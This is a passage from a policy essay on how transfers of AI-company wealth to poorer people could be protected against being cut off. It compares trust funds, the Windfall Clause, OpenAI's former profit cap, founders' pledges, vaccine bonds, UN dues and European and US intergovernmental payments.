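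Nauru, a Pacific island of some 10,000 people, shows how quickly a fund can lose its value. The Asian Development Bank estimated that Nauru's trust for phosphate royalties fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to A$138 million in 2002. The government borrowed heavily, bought hotels and office towers overseas, and backed a London musical that soon closed. When Nauru could not repay its loans, lenders took much of the property. The same small group of politicians controlled the trust and the borrowing, and they published few accounts that could have warned islanders.

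The World Bank acted as an outside check on Chad's oil fund. To win the bank's support for an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved 10% of its direct oil revenue for future generations and most of the rest for priorities such as health and education. The revenue went through an account in London. But once the oil was flowing, Chad's parliament abolished the future generations fund and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans in January 2006 and had the account frozen. Chad threatened to stop the flow of oil, and the two sides compromised. In 2008, with oil prices high, Chad repaid the pipeline loans early and the arrangement ended.

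The World Bank had influence only while Chad needed its money. An AI company might likewise accept strict conditions while it needs permits, capital or public goodwill, then escape them once it is rich. Shares the company had already handed over would then be worth more than a promise to hand them over later.

The Crop Trust is a small example of a global endowment that works. Founded in 2004, it helps pay for gene banks, which store seeds so that breeders can develop new crops. In 2018 it promised $1.4 million a year, permanently, to the world's largest rice collection, in the Philippines. At an annual payout of 4%, that takes $35 million of capital. The trust is an international organisation, so no single government owns its assets.

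It has had trouble growing, though. At the time of the rice agreement, its endowment was around $300 million against a target of $850 million. Ministers are reluctant to give to an endowment because $100 million given to an ordinary programme funds $100 million of activity, while the same gift to an endowment produces $4 million a year. Seed banks also need a small and predictable sum, whereas a global income floor would have to overcome the same reluctance on a scale tens of thousands of times larger.

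### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already holds AI wealth on the scale that a serious transfer would need. Its tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained, listed holdings of about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). No other American charity has as much. The total consisted of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

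The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held at year-end. That ratio is an unfair measure of its generosity, because it began the year with only about $14 million on hand and OpenAI did not complete the restructuring until October. The 2026 figures are a better test. In the past eight months, the foundation has approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

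A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the year-end holdings. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, puts the planned 2026 payout at 0.45%, presumably because OpenAI's value has risen since. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what OpenAI calls AI resilience. Spending that amount at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

Little of this money has been for poor people abroad. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the first wave of this community programme gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations, all in the United States. The foundation added $9.5 million in a second wave and promised another $50 million for 2026. Vota notes that applicants must be based in the United States and work mainly there, which rules out a health charity in Kisumu, Kenya, that could use the money equally well. The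 foundation's medical research could eventually help people everywhere, but it does not give them an income.

The OpenAI Foundation can pay so little partly because it is a public charity. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, but public charities don't. If the rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year, enough to pay the Kenyan trial's $270 to about 31 million people.

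Another reason is that OpenAI pays no dividend and its shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, so the foundation must find private buyers or raise cash some other way. The company has filed confidentially to go public, according to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026), and a listing would make regular sales much easier. The foundation can sell shares without losing control of the company, because it has a special right to appoint the directors. But when OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and directors who want a high share price have a reason to avoid large sales.

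A new foundation also needs people to choose and check grants. Vota reports that the foundation was still hiring across its programmes in August. The staffing shortage should become a weaker excuse with time, and sending cash directly to people requires fewer specialists than funding medical research.

The Gates Foundation has a smaller endowment than the OpenAI Foundation but approved a $9 billion budget for 2026. It is subject to the 5% rule, holds assets it can sell, employs experienced staff and plans to close in 2045, so its trustees would find it hard to leave the money unspent. The OpenAI Foundation faces none of these pressures, only public attention, and nobody outside it can demand a payment.

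The foundation could reasonably wait, because if OpenAI's value doubles, shares it keeps today will pay for twice as much later. But the value could also fall. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and below the company's own projections, according to a report linked from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A rule that started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year to 4% would leave time to hire staff and stop the foundation from waiting indefinitely for a better price.

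### Checks before relying on a fund

A fund's size says little about whether it will pay. The people with power over its shares and its budget matter more.

| Fund | Who can sell | Who sets the payout | Where the assets are | Who could take them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | A state corporation | Legislature and governor | Worldwide | Voters, by amending the constitution |
| Norway | The central bank | Parliament | Outside Norway | Parliament, or a host government |
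| Sanders's proposal | Nobody | Congress | United States | Congress |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board | Its board | Almost all in one US company | US authorities |

Banning a fund from selling its shares protects the capital from being spent, but it makes payments depend on dividends. If trustees can sell without limit, they can spend everything, as Nauru's trustees did. A fund could let its managers sell only as many shares as they need to make the scheduled payment or buy other investments.

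The payout rule should specify both the total paid out and how much of it goes to recipients, unlike Alaska's law, which fixes only the total. For a global fund, the rule should also say which countries' residents qualify. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund may pay "specific populations", but recipients cannot vote out the people who choose those populations.

Moving the fund's headquarters abroad would give it only limited protection, because a fund in Geneva that owned shares in Californian companies would still depend on the US government. The government can freeze foreigners' assets under its sanctions laws, and in 2022 it blocked about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. It also taxes dividends that US companies pay to foreign shareholders at 30% unless a treaty or exemption applies. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have removed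 the exemption for some foreign governments, but Congress dropped that part before the bill became law.

Even Norway faced this pressure after its fund sold its shares in the American machinery maker Caterpillar on ethical grounds in 2025. The US State Department objected publicly, and a senator threatened trade penalties. A fund that paid Africans and Asians from the profits of American AI companies would be easier to attack politically.

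A fund could protect itself somewhat by diversifying gradually. If it sold a tenth of its remaining AI shares every year and bought assets in many other countries, it would have about 35% of the original shares left after ten years. It would be less exposed to US government decisions and to a slump in AI, but it would miss much of the gain if AI companies kept growing. The Global Justice Fund's plan to buy a tenth of the world's capital would spread the risk further.

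## Bind the payers by contract, law or treaty

A company that has handed over shares can't easily take them back, but many plans for sharing an AI windfall rely on a promise to pay later. Such a promise costs the payer little until the windfall arrives, so the payer gains by rewriting it just when there is money to share.

Suppose a firm promises to pay out $100 billion if it earns a windfall, and the chance of that is 1%. The promise has an expected cost of $1 billion. If signing it brings $2 billion worth of goodwill, easier hiring and friendlier regulators, the board should sign. But if the windfall comes, the firm owes the full $100 billion and has already had most of the benefits. Its shareholders then gain from breaking the promise unless that would cost them more than $100 billion. Economists call this time inconsistency. Governments face it too. Chad, for example, dropped its oil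 agreement once high prices meant it no longer depended on the World Bank's loans.

### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause*, published in 2020, proposes that AI firms sign a contract with a distributor while a windfall is still unlikely. The distributor would receive the money and spend it for the benefit of humanity. A university or a state could sign too, but the paper concentrates on private companies because they lead the field.

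The contract measures a firm's yearly profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profits, as a share of gross world product, so the firm's obligations adjust with the size of the world economy. The report's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. The last column shows what a firm earning 2% of 2026 world output, or $2.56 trillion, would owe.

| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed at 2% |
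|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | $256 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The total is $267.5 billion, or about 10% of the firm's profit. That would give about 990 million people the $270 a year paid in the Kenyan trial. But the payment would swing widely, as with any levy above a threshold. If the firm's profit halved the next year, it would owe only $11.5 billion, 96% less.

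When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached the second bracket. Alphabet's 2025 net profit of $132 billion would now just reach it, and the company would owe 1% of the excess, or about $40 million. The bill would be somewhat higher if it were based on profit before tax. Such small early payments give the distributor a reason to set itself up, and they would make it harder for the firm to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

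No AI company appears to have signed such a contract.

### The case that it would be valid

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may give to charity if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. Courts there have taken guidance from federal tax rules, which allowed companies to deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. The report argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the board made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that does not mean the original award was excessive.

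The report estimates the expected cost for a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise cost about $649 million in 2019. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in that one year. (All these sums are in 2010 dollars.)

The low figure depends on the windfall being unlikely and far away. With a 20% chance of a windfall and a first payment ten years away, the same calculation gives about $340 billion, which a board would find much harder to defend as a reasonable gift. The report warns that firms will become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer.

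A court would also have to treat the promise as binding. The distributor could secure this by taking on duties in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity. But American courts often enforce promises to charities even without an exchange, especially when someone has relied on them. In a standard legal example, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest.

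Objecting shareholders would probably have three years from the signing to sue, because Delaware courts do not treat each later payment under a contract as a new wrong. Judges are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, here the distributor.

The distributor would normally sue a firm that didn't pay. In case the distributor is weak or corrupt, the report suggests giving an outside party a contractual right to sue the distributor's managers, which otherwise usually only a state attorney general can do. Another version would put the money in a trust with every living person as a beneficiary, so that anyone could hold the trustees to account.

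The legal argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on a contract like this one. The only Delaware case the report found on the size of a corporate gift ended in a court-approved settlement.

### Ways out of the contract

A firm could try to move its profits to a company that had not signed the contract. *The Windfall Clause* argues that the contract can cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries. If the firm sold its AI business to an outsider, the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the business was worth. The firm also could not legally empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because Delaware companies can pay dividends only out of what remains after their debts.

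These replies work less well against a spin-off, in which a company gives its shareholders shares in a new, separate company without being paid for them. A firm earning 2% of world output could split in half. Each half would owe $11.5 billion, so together they would owe $23 billion instead of $267.5 billion. To prevent this, the contract would have to base the payment on the two companies' combined profits, even after their owners changed.

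Reinvestment is harder to police. A firm could spend most of its income on research and report little profit, and an outsider could not easily tell how much of that research was necessary. The report leaves the accounting rules for later work, partly to keep firms free to invest sensibly. It suggests basing the payment on the firm's stock market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it lost money.

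A firm could also delay crossing a threshold. The report points out that a firm's total bill rises smoothly with profit, so the firm keeps at least half of each extra dollar, even in the top bracket. But the marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20% at one threshold. A firm that moved $100 billion of profit from a year in the 20% bracket to a year in the 1% bracket would save $19 billion. Basing the bill on average profits over several years would remove much of that gain.

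Investors may prefer a rival that has not signed the clause. The report suggests that firms could pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on profits. Paying in shares makes little difference by itself, because a firm that owes cash can raise it by selling shares. Exempting new investors would help the firm raise money but weaken the promise with every funding round. If founders signed the clause and later sold 99% of the company to exempt investors, only 1% of its shares would still carry the obligation.

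The report's legal defences mostly address shareholder objections. They would not stop the firm and the distributor from agreeing to change the terms, which the parties to a contract can usually do. A distributor short of money might accept $20 billion now instead of an uncertain $200 billion later. Outside review and a third party with the right to sue would make such a deal harder.

Governments can override the contract. The report accepts that a private promise cannot prevent a tax. It would let a fair global tax replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one, and proposes an independent body to decide whether a tax qualifies. That body could cancel what the firm owed the distributor, but it could not stop a government from collecting its tax. The report also argues that governments would hesitate to seize a company that had promised to share its profits with the world. This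 seems optimistic about the company's home government, which would gain a great deal by keeping the money.

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars could also outspend the distributor in court or pressure lawmakers. The report's remedies include making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor shares in the firm, and giving the distributor access to any AI the firm could use in the lawsuit. The report concedes that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

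### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind and later replaced it. In March 2019 it created a company under its nonprofit to raise money from investors. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019), so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The nonprofit would own any returns above the cap.

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online discussion of the terms, reports that Sam Altman put the cap in single digits in 2021. Press reports in 2023 described a change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in under four years.

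Under OpenAI's 2019 terms, only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake in the company, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped structure with ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Altman also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that better access to capital would also make mergers and acquisitions easier. Competition for investors had thus become a reason to remove the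 cap, much as critics of the Windfall Clause would expect.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but the page does not give the amount.

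Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The total of the old caps is not public, so suppose investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. The table leaves out the warrant and any later dilution.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit under the old cap | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
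| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the nonprofit gained if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion and lost if it is worth more. It now has money it can use before any windfall arrives, but it gave up most of the windfall, which the cap had reserved for everyone else.

The parties to OpenAI's contract, including the nonprofit that held humanity's claim, agreed to change it, so OpenAI did not break it. The public had no vote and could not sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, were the main outside check. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, says that OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with them, and their involvement helped to keep the nonprofit in control of the company, although it did not preserve the cap.

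A contract for an AI transfer should specify who may agree to weaken it, because a firm whose board overlaps with the distributor's would largely control both sides of the negotiation.

### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the promise has no legal force. It was worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 stock market listing, which is more than most aid budgets and an average of $16 billion per founder. The company's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled when they will give, how much each gift will be or who will receive it.

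Without that wording, a charity might claim that it had relied on the promise. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched for billionaires, is also non-binding. Founders Pledge instead asks technology entrepreneurs to sign a binding commitment to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

Anthropic's founders would keep their voting power after giving away the shares they have pledged. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder keeps a say in those votes as long as they hold 2% of their original shares. This removes one common reason to delay giving, although the founders generally cannot sell or give away most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

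Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is somewhat firmer because the company has already put 846.8 million shares into it, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. But the company has not announced a timetable for payouts, and as the fund's owner it controls the money until the fund pays someone outside Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also expects pressure for profits after the listing to test the company's wider commitment to the public.

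Some employees' gifts may become more secure than either. Once an employee gives shares to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity, the employee cannot take them back. But these accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so it can be a long time before anyone benefits from the gift.

### Bonds backed by government pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which raises money for Gavi, has made governments' promises much harder to break. A government signs a legally binding agreement to pay a fixed sum each year, in some cases for more than twenty years. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, gives the proceeds to Gavi and repays the investors as the governments' money arrives. Its first bond raised $1 billion in November 2006.

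Suppose governments promise $100 million a year for twenty years. If IFFIm could borrow at 4%, those payments would support at most $1.36 billion of spending at the start. The governments would pay $2 billion in total, including $640 million in interest. In practice IFFIm borrows less than the maximum, which leaves a cushion for investors.

Under the agreements, governments may pay slightly less than they pledged only if countries that receive vaccines fall far behind on their debts to the IMF. This uncertainty about how much governments would pay helped persuade the EU's statistics office in 2005 not to count the pledges as government debt. Ministers could therefore make a promise firm enough to borrow against without adding the whole sum to the national debt at once.

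No donor is known to have defaulted in IFFIm's first twenty years, even though two donors, Italy and Spain, sharply cut their total aid during the euro crisis. By contrast, the United States withheld money it had promised to both Gavi and the African Development Fund through ordinary pledges. But the United States has never joined IFFIm, and American law generally prevents officials from committing money that Congress has not yet approved. IFFIm's good record therefore comes partly from having donors that were willing and able to bind themselves.

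The bonds change who suffers from a default. If a government withholds an ordinary pledge, the immediate losers may be children in Niger, who have no influence over it, whereas withholding a payment to IFFIm threatens investors who may also buy that government's debt. Those investors can claim only against IFFIm, but a government that breaks a signed financial agreement may worry about its own cost of borrowing.

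Protecting these payments can make other aid less secure. If a government has committed 10% of its aid budget to bonds and cuts the total by 40%, the rest of its aid must shrink by 44%. The arrangement also makes money available sooner without making it last longer, so the governments have to decide again after twenty years.

A recurring transfer could soften that problem with a rolling commitment, in which the payer adds one more year to a ten-year promise each year. A government that refused to extend it would still owe nine years of payments, long enough to span at least one change of government in most democracies. Recipients would also know years in advance that the money might stop.

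### UN dues

The rules on United Nations dues are stricter in wording than most aid pledges, but large members often pay late. The UN Charter obliges every member to pay the share that the General Assembly sets. The US share of the regular budget is 22%. A member that owes as much as its dues for the previous two years loses its vote in the Assembly, unless it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. A member that loses its Assembly vote still keeps any vote it has on the Security Council.

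Suspending a member's vote in the UN General Assembly can work on smaller payers. Iran lost its vote over unpaid dues and got it back in January 2022, after South Korea paid about $18 million of those dues from frozen Iranian funds. The rule was harder to enforce against the Soviet Union, which by 1964 owed two years' dues, enough to lose its vote, because it refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed. The Assembly avoided formal votes for almost the whole session so that nobody had to apply the rule, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce it.

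The United States later used its own arrears to bargain. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay a large part of them in return for reforms and a lower American share. The following year UN members cut that share from 25% to 22%, a lasting reduction of 12% that withholding money had helped to win.

UN members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier. By early February 2026 the United States owed about $2.2 billion, including its 2026 dues. That was more than 95% of all unpaid regular dues. It paid about $160 million later that month. The UN had already cut its 2026 regular budget by about 7%, so much of the harm from non-payment fell on the organisation and the people it serves.

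A member can also leave. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on condition that the country gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current year. The United States gave the notice, but it still owed about $260 million in dues when its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and nobody could make it pay. It is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for the third time at the end of December 2026.

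A treaty for an AI transfer would face the same difficulty. If the United States supplied most of the money, expelling it or taking away its vote would hurt the fund more than it would hurt the United States.

### What it costs to break each promise

The commitments below run from the easiest to break to the hardest. The order is a judgement and would change for some payers. For example, a small state may value its UN vote more than a large one does.

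| Commitment | What the payer loses by breaking it |
|---|---|
| Founder's revocable pledge | Reputation |
| Ordinary aid pledge | Reputation and some influence over the fund |
| UN dues | Possibly a General Assembly vote, after two years |
| Profit contract such as the Windfall Clause | The cost of a lawsuit or of a deal with the distributor |
| Pledge that backs bonds | Trust among investors who may also lend to the payer |
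| Shares already given to an independent fund | The payer cannot take them back without help from a court or government |

The UN Charter is a treaty with a written penalty, but it ranks below a bond agreement because large payers have little to fear from that penalty. A profit contract could rank higher or lower than it does here. A firm that refused to pay might still have to pay the full sum if the distributor was independent and a court was willing to enforce the contract, but it might pay only a fraction if the distributor was friendly to it.

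A firm could raise the cost of breaking its promise by leaving a deposit with the distributor. Suppose it deposited shares worth three years of payments and would lose them if it missed a payment. Skipping one annual payment would then cost the firm three times what it saved. But leaving for good would still be profitable, because the firm would lose three years of payments to avoid an endless series of equal payments worth about ten years of payments, at the 10% discount rate that *The Windfall Clause* uses for internet companies.

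The deposit would therefore have to exceed ten years of payments to make leaving unprofitable. Few firms would agree to that after a windfall, but a young company might set aside the shares while they were still cheap. If it later left, the distributor could keep and invest the deposit. At a 4% return after inflation, ten years of payments would permanently cover 40% of the annual transfer.

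## Give the paying countries a reason to continue

A deposit punishes a payer for leaving. A payer may also stay because it gets something it wants from the arrangement every year.

National pensions last partly because their recipients can defend them. Almost 70 million Americans receive Social Security, and older Americans vote more than younger ones. In 2005 President George W. Bush had just been re-elected, and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. He proposed moving part of the programme into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans more politically active because it gave them income, free time and a benefit to protect.

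People who receive money from abroad can't do this. They have no vote in the paying country, and politicians there can win votes by promising to spend the money at home. Yet some transfers between states have continued for decades. In the four cases below, the payer gets something in return.

### Norway's payments to poorer EU members

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives them access to the EU's single market without EU membership. They have financed projects in poorer member states since the EEA Agreement took effect in 1994, according to the history published by their scheme, now called EEA and Norway Grants. The sums for the last four funding periods come from Devex's *European Economic Area (EEA) and Norway Grants* and two Norwegian government publications, *Working Together for a Green, Competitive and Inclusive Europe* and *EEA and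 Norway Grants 2021–2028*.

| Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–09 | €1.3 billion | €260 million |
| 2009–14 | €1.79 billion | €358 million |
| 2014–21 | €2.8 billion | €400 million |
| 2021–28 | €3.27 billion | €467 million |

Norway supplies about 97% of the current funding, which is roughly €80 a year per Norwegian. The yearly average has risen by 30% since 2009–14, but European consumer prices have risen by about as much, so the real value has hardly changed.

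Norway's main return is access to the market where it sells most of its exports. The grants also come with smaller trade deals. The parties signed the current agreement on the same day as protocols that let some Norwegian and Icelandic fish into the EU duty-free, according to the European Commission's *The EU and the EEA EFTA States have signed the agreement* (2024).

The parties have renewed the payments every time, but they sign the agreements late. The current period began in May 2021, talks opened in June 2022, and the parties signed in September 2024, forty months after the start. The two previous agreements were also more than a year late. Recipients did not lose the money for the years before the signing, because the total covers all seven years and projects can draw on it until April 2031, as the Norwegian government's *Norway signs agreement with The Czech Republic on EEA and Norway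 Grants* explains. Older projects also kept running during the talks. Families who need a transfer to buy food could not wait this long, although a research laboratory can wait for a grant.

Recipients can interrupt the transfer too. Hungary was due to receive €214.6 million for 2014–21 but lost it in a dispute over who would run the part reserved for civil society groups. *92 milliárd forintos támogatásról sikerült megállapodnia a magyar kormánynak Norvégiával* (Czinkóczi, 2026) reports that Viktor Orbán's government preferred to give up the money. A later government signed a new agreement worth over €254 million in October 2026 (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Norway resumes cooperation with Hungary through the EEA and Norway Grants*, 2026). A global dividend could face the same problem if a government objected to foreigners paying its citizens directly.

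### Switzerland's freeze and its planned regular payment

Switzerland is outside the EU and the EEA, and trades with the EU under more than 100 separate agreements. It has made two contributions of CHF 1.3 billion each to poorer EU members, one from 2007 and one from 2019. Swiss voters approved the law behind the first contribution in a 2006 referendum, with 53.4% in favour.

The Swiss parliament approved the second contribution in December 2019 but barred the government from committing any of it while the EU discriminated against Switzerland, according to the Federal Council's *European policy* (2021). The EU had stopped recognising Switzerland's stock market rules. In May 2021 the Swiss government ended talks on a broader treaty, then asked parliament to release the money as a sign of goodwill. Swissinfo's *Brussels welcomes release of Swiss ‘cohesion payment’* describes such payments as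 an entry fee to the single market.

The lower house voted to release the money by 131 to 55, and the upper house by 30 to 9. According to Le News (2021), Roger Köppel, a member of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, objected that paying a blackmailer invites more blackmail. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, admitted that the money would not guarantee Switzerland a place in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Swiss researchers waited more than three years to regain broad access to the programme.

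The first agreements with recipient countries followed in 2022, according to the chronology in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Second Swiss Contribution*. So the exchange that had stopped the payments also restarted them, ten years after the last instalment of the first contribution.

One supporter told parliament that the contribution came to CHF 15 per inhabitant, while Switzerland's agreements with the EU were worth CHF 4,500 per inhabitant each year, Swissinfo reported. The second figure is a campaigner's estimate, but the payment would still be a bargain if the true value were a tenth as large. The argument works only if voters believe that refusing to pay would put the agreements at risk.

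A new treaty would make the payments regular. The Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss contribution* (2026) sets them at CHF 350 million a year from 2030 to 2036, followed by further seven-year periods. At each renewal, the two sides would adjust the sum for inflation and could raise or lower it by at most 10% for political reasons. If Switzerland got the full 10% cut three times in a row, it would still pay 73% of the original real sum in the 2050s. At IDA's rate of decline, donor money would fall below that level in about fifteen years.

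The EU could also penalize Switzerland for breaking the treaty by taking compensatory measures under other agreements in the same package, according to the European Commission. A Swiss finance minister who wanted to save CHF 350 million would therefore have to consider what exporters might lose. Not paying UN dues carries no comparable penalty, because the General Assembly can take away a member's vote but cannot restrict its trade.

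But tying the payment to trade also exposes it to disputes about the rest of the package. Switzerland and the EU signed in March 2026, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss upper house backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026), but it toughened the rules on immigration and referendums (Le News, *Switzerland's upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026).

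Two committees of the Swiss lower house disagree about what kind of referendum to hold on the package. One voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum and the other voted 15 to 10 for an optional one, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026). A mandatory referendum would require a majority of cantons as well as voters, so the contribution could fail because voters in small cantons dislike the immigration rules, even if most Swiss are happy to pay.

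### EU cohesion funds

The EU's own transfers to poorer regions are far larger. They began with a regional fund in 1975 and total about €392 billion for 2021–27, nearly a third of the EU's long-term budget. Richer regions also receive some of the money, so the net transfer between countries is smaller.

In this case the recipients do vote. Every member state must agree to the seven-year budget, so Poland or Portugal can block a deal that gives it too little. In 1991 Spain's prime minister, Felipe González, threatened to block the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro, unless it included more money for poorer members. The final treaty set up the Cohesion Fund. The richer members got a common currency and a larger market for their exporters.

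Payers have also used their vetoes to obtain discounts. Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had their contributions for 2021–27 reduced by a combined €7.6 billion or so a year. A designer should expect the largest payers to demand similar discounts in return for agreeing to renew.

EU law also reduces the harm from a failed negotiation. If members can't agree on a new long-term budget in time, the spending limits from the last year of the old one stay in force, so a government can't end the whole budget by refusing to sign the next one. Cohesion programmes still need their own legal rules, though, and these arrived six months late in 2021.

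The UK left the EU in 2020, after the Leave campaign claimed in 2016 that membership cost £350 million a week. EU cohesion spending continued without one of its largest payers, though at a lower real value. Other members had strong reasons to stay, and the UK lost the market access that its payments had helped to secure.

### American payments to three Pacific states

The United States pays the Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau under the Compacts of Free Association. The compacts took effect in 1986 for the first two and in 1994 for Palau. In return, the United States controls defence across a stretch of the Pacific about as wide as the American mainland and can keep other countries' forces out. It also tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Islanders can live and work in the United States without a visa.

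In March 2024 Congress approved about $6.5 billion in assistance over twenty years: $3.3 billion for Micronesia, $2.3 billion for the Marshall Islands and $889 million for Palau. That averages $325 million a year for fewer than 200,000 people, or at least $1,600 per person. One law covers all twenty years, so the payments don't depend on a new vote each year.

Before that, Congress had renewed the funding late. Palau's first fifteen years of assistance ended in 2009, and the two governments signed an extension in 2010, but Congress did not fully fund it until 2018. In the meantime, it paid about $13 million a year. The 2024 law came five months after the other two countries' funding had expired, and temporary spending bills filled the gap.

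The compacts had included a plan to end the yearly grants. From 2004 the United States reduced the grants to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands slightly each year and put the difference into trust funds, whose income was supposed to replace the grants after 2023. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated a 41% chance that Micronesia's fund would be unable to pay anything in at least one of its first ten years. The United States renewed the grants instead of ending them, and promised to add about $1.3 billion to the three countries' trust funds.

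Since November 2025, the Marshall Islands has used its fund to support a basic income, offering every resident citizen about $200 every three months. This may be the closest existing program to a cross-border dividend, and it gives each person about three times the yearly payment in the Kenyan trial. The program exists because the United States wants military rights in the islands and because it tested nuclear weapons there, which gave the Marshallese a claim to compensation.

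### Exchange, closeness or small size

These transfers may also have survived because the payers feel close to the recipients or barely notice the cost. The table compares the four, using approximate national incomes.

| Transfer | Yearly sum | Share of payer's income | Longest delay | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA and Norway Grants | €467 million | 0.1% for Norway | 40 months | Single market, fish quotas |
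| Swiss contribution | CHF 130 million; 350 million planned | 0.015%; 0.04% planned | About 10 years | Parts of the single market |
| EU cohesion funds | €56 billion | 0.3% | 6 months | Single market, members' consent |
| US compacts | $325 million | 0.001% | Over 8 years, for Palau | Military control |

Small size cannot be the whole explanation. Cohesion spending takes a larger share of the payers' income than ODA does, though some of it returns to them, and it had the shortest delay. The compacts cost the United States almost nothing relative to its income, yet Palau waited longer than Norway's recipients did. A very small payment draws little opposition, but it also has few legislators who will fight for it.

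Geographic closeness explains little about the compacts, since the islands are thousands of miles from Washington. In Europe, the UK is about as near to Poland as Norway is, and richer than Poland, but after leaving the single market it stopped joining new rounds of payments to poorer members and only settled old commitments. It agreed to pay for Horizon Europe again from 2024 because its researchers wanted access.

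Payments can also fall when the exchange ends. The United States gave the Philippines large sums while it had military bases there. American aid dropped steeply after the Philippine Senate rejected a new bases treaty in 1991, though the end of the Cold War also contributed.

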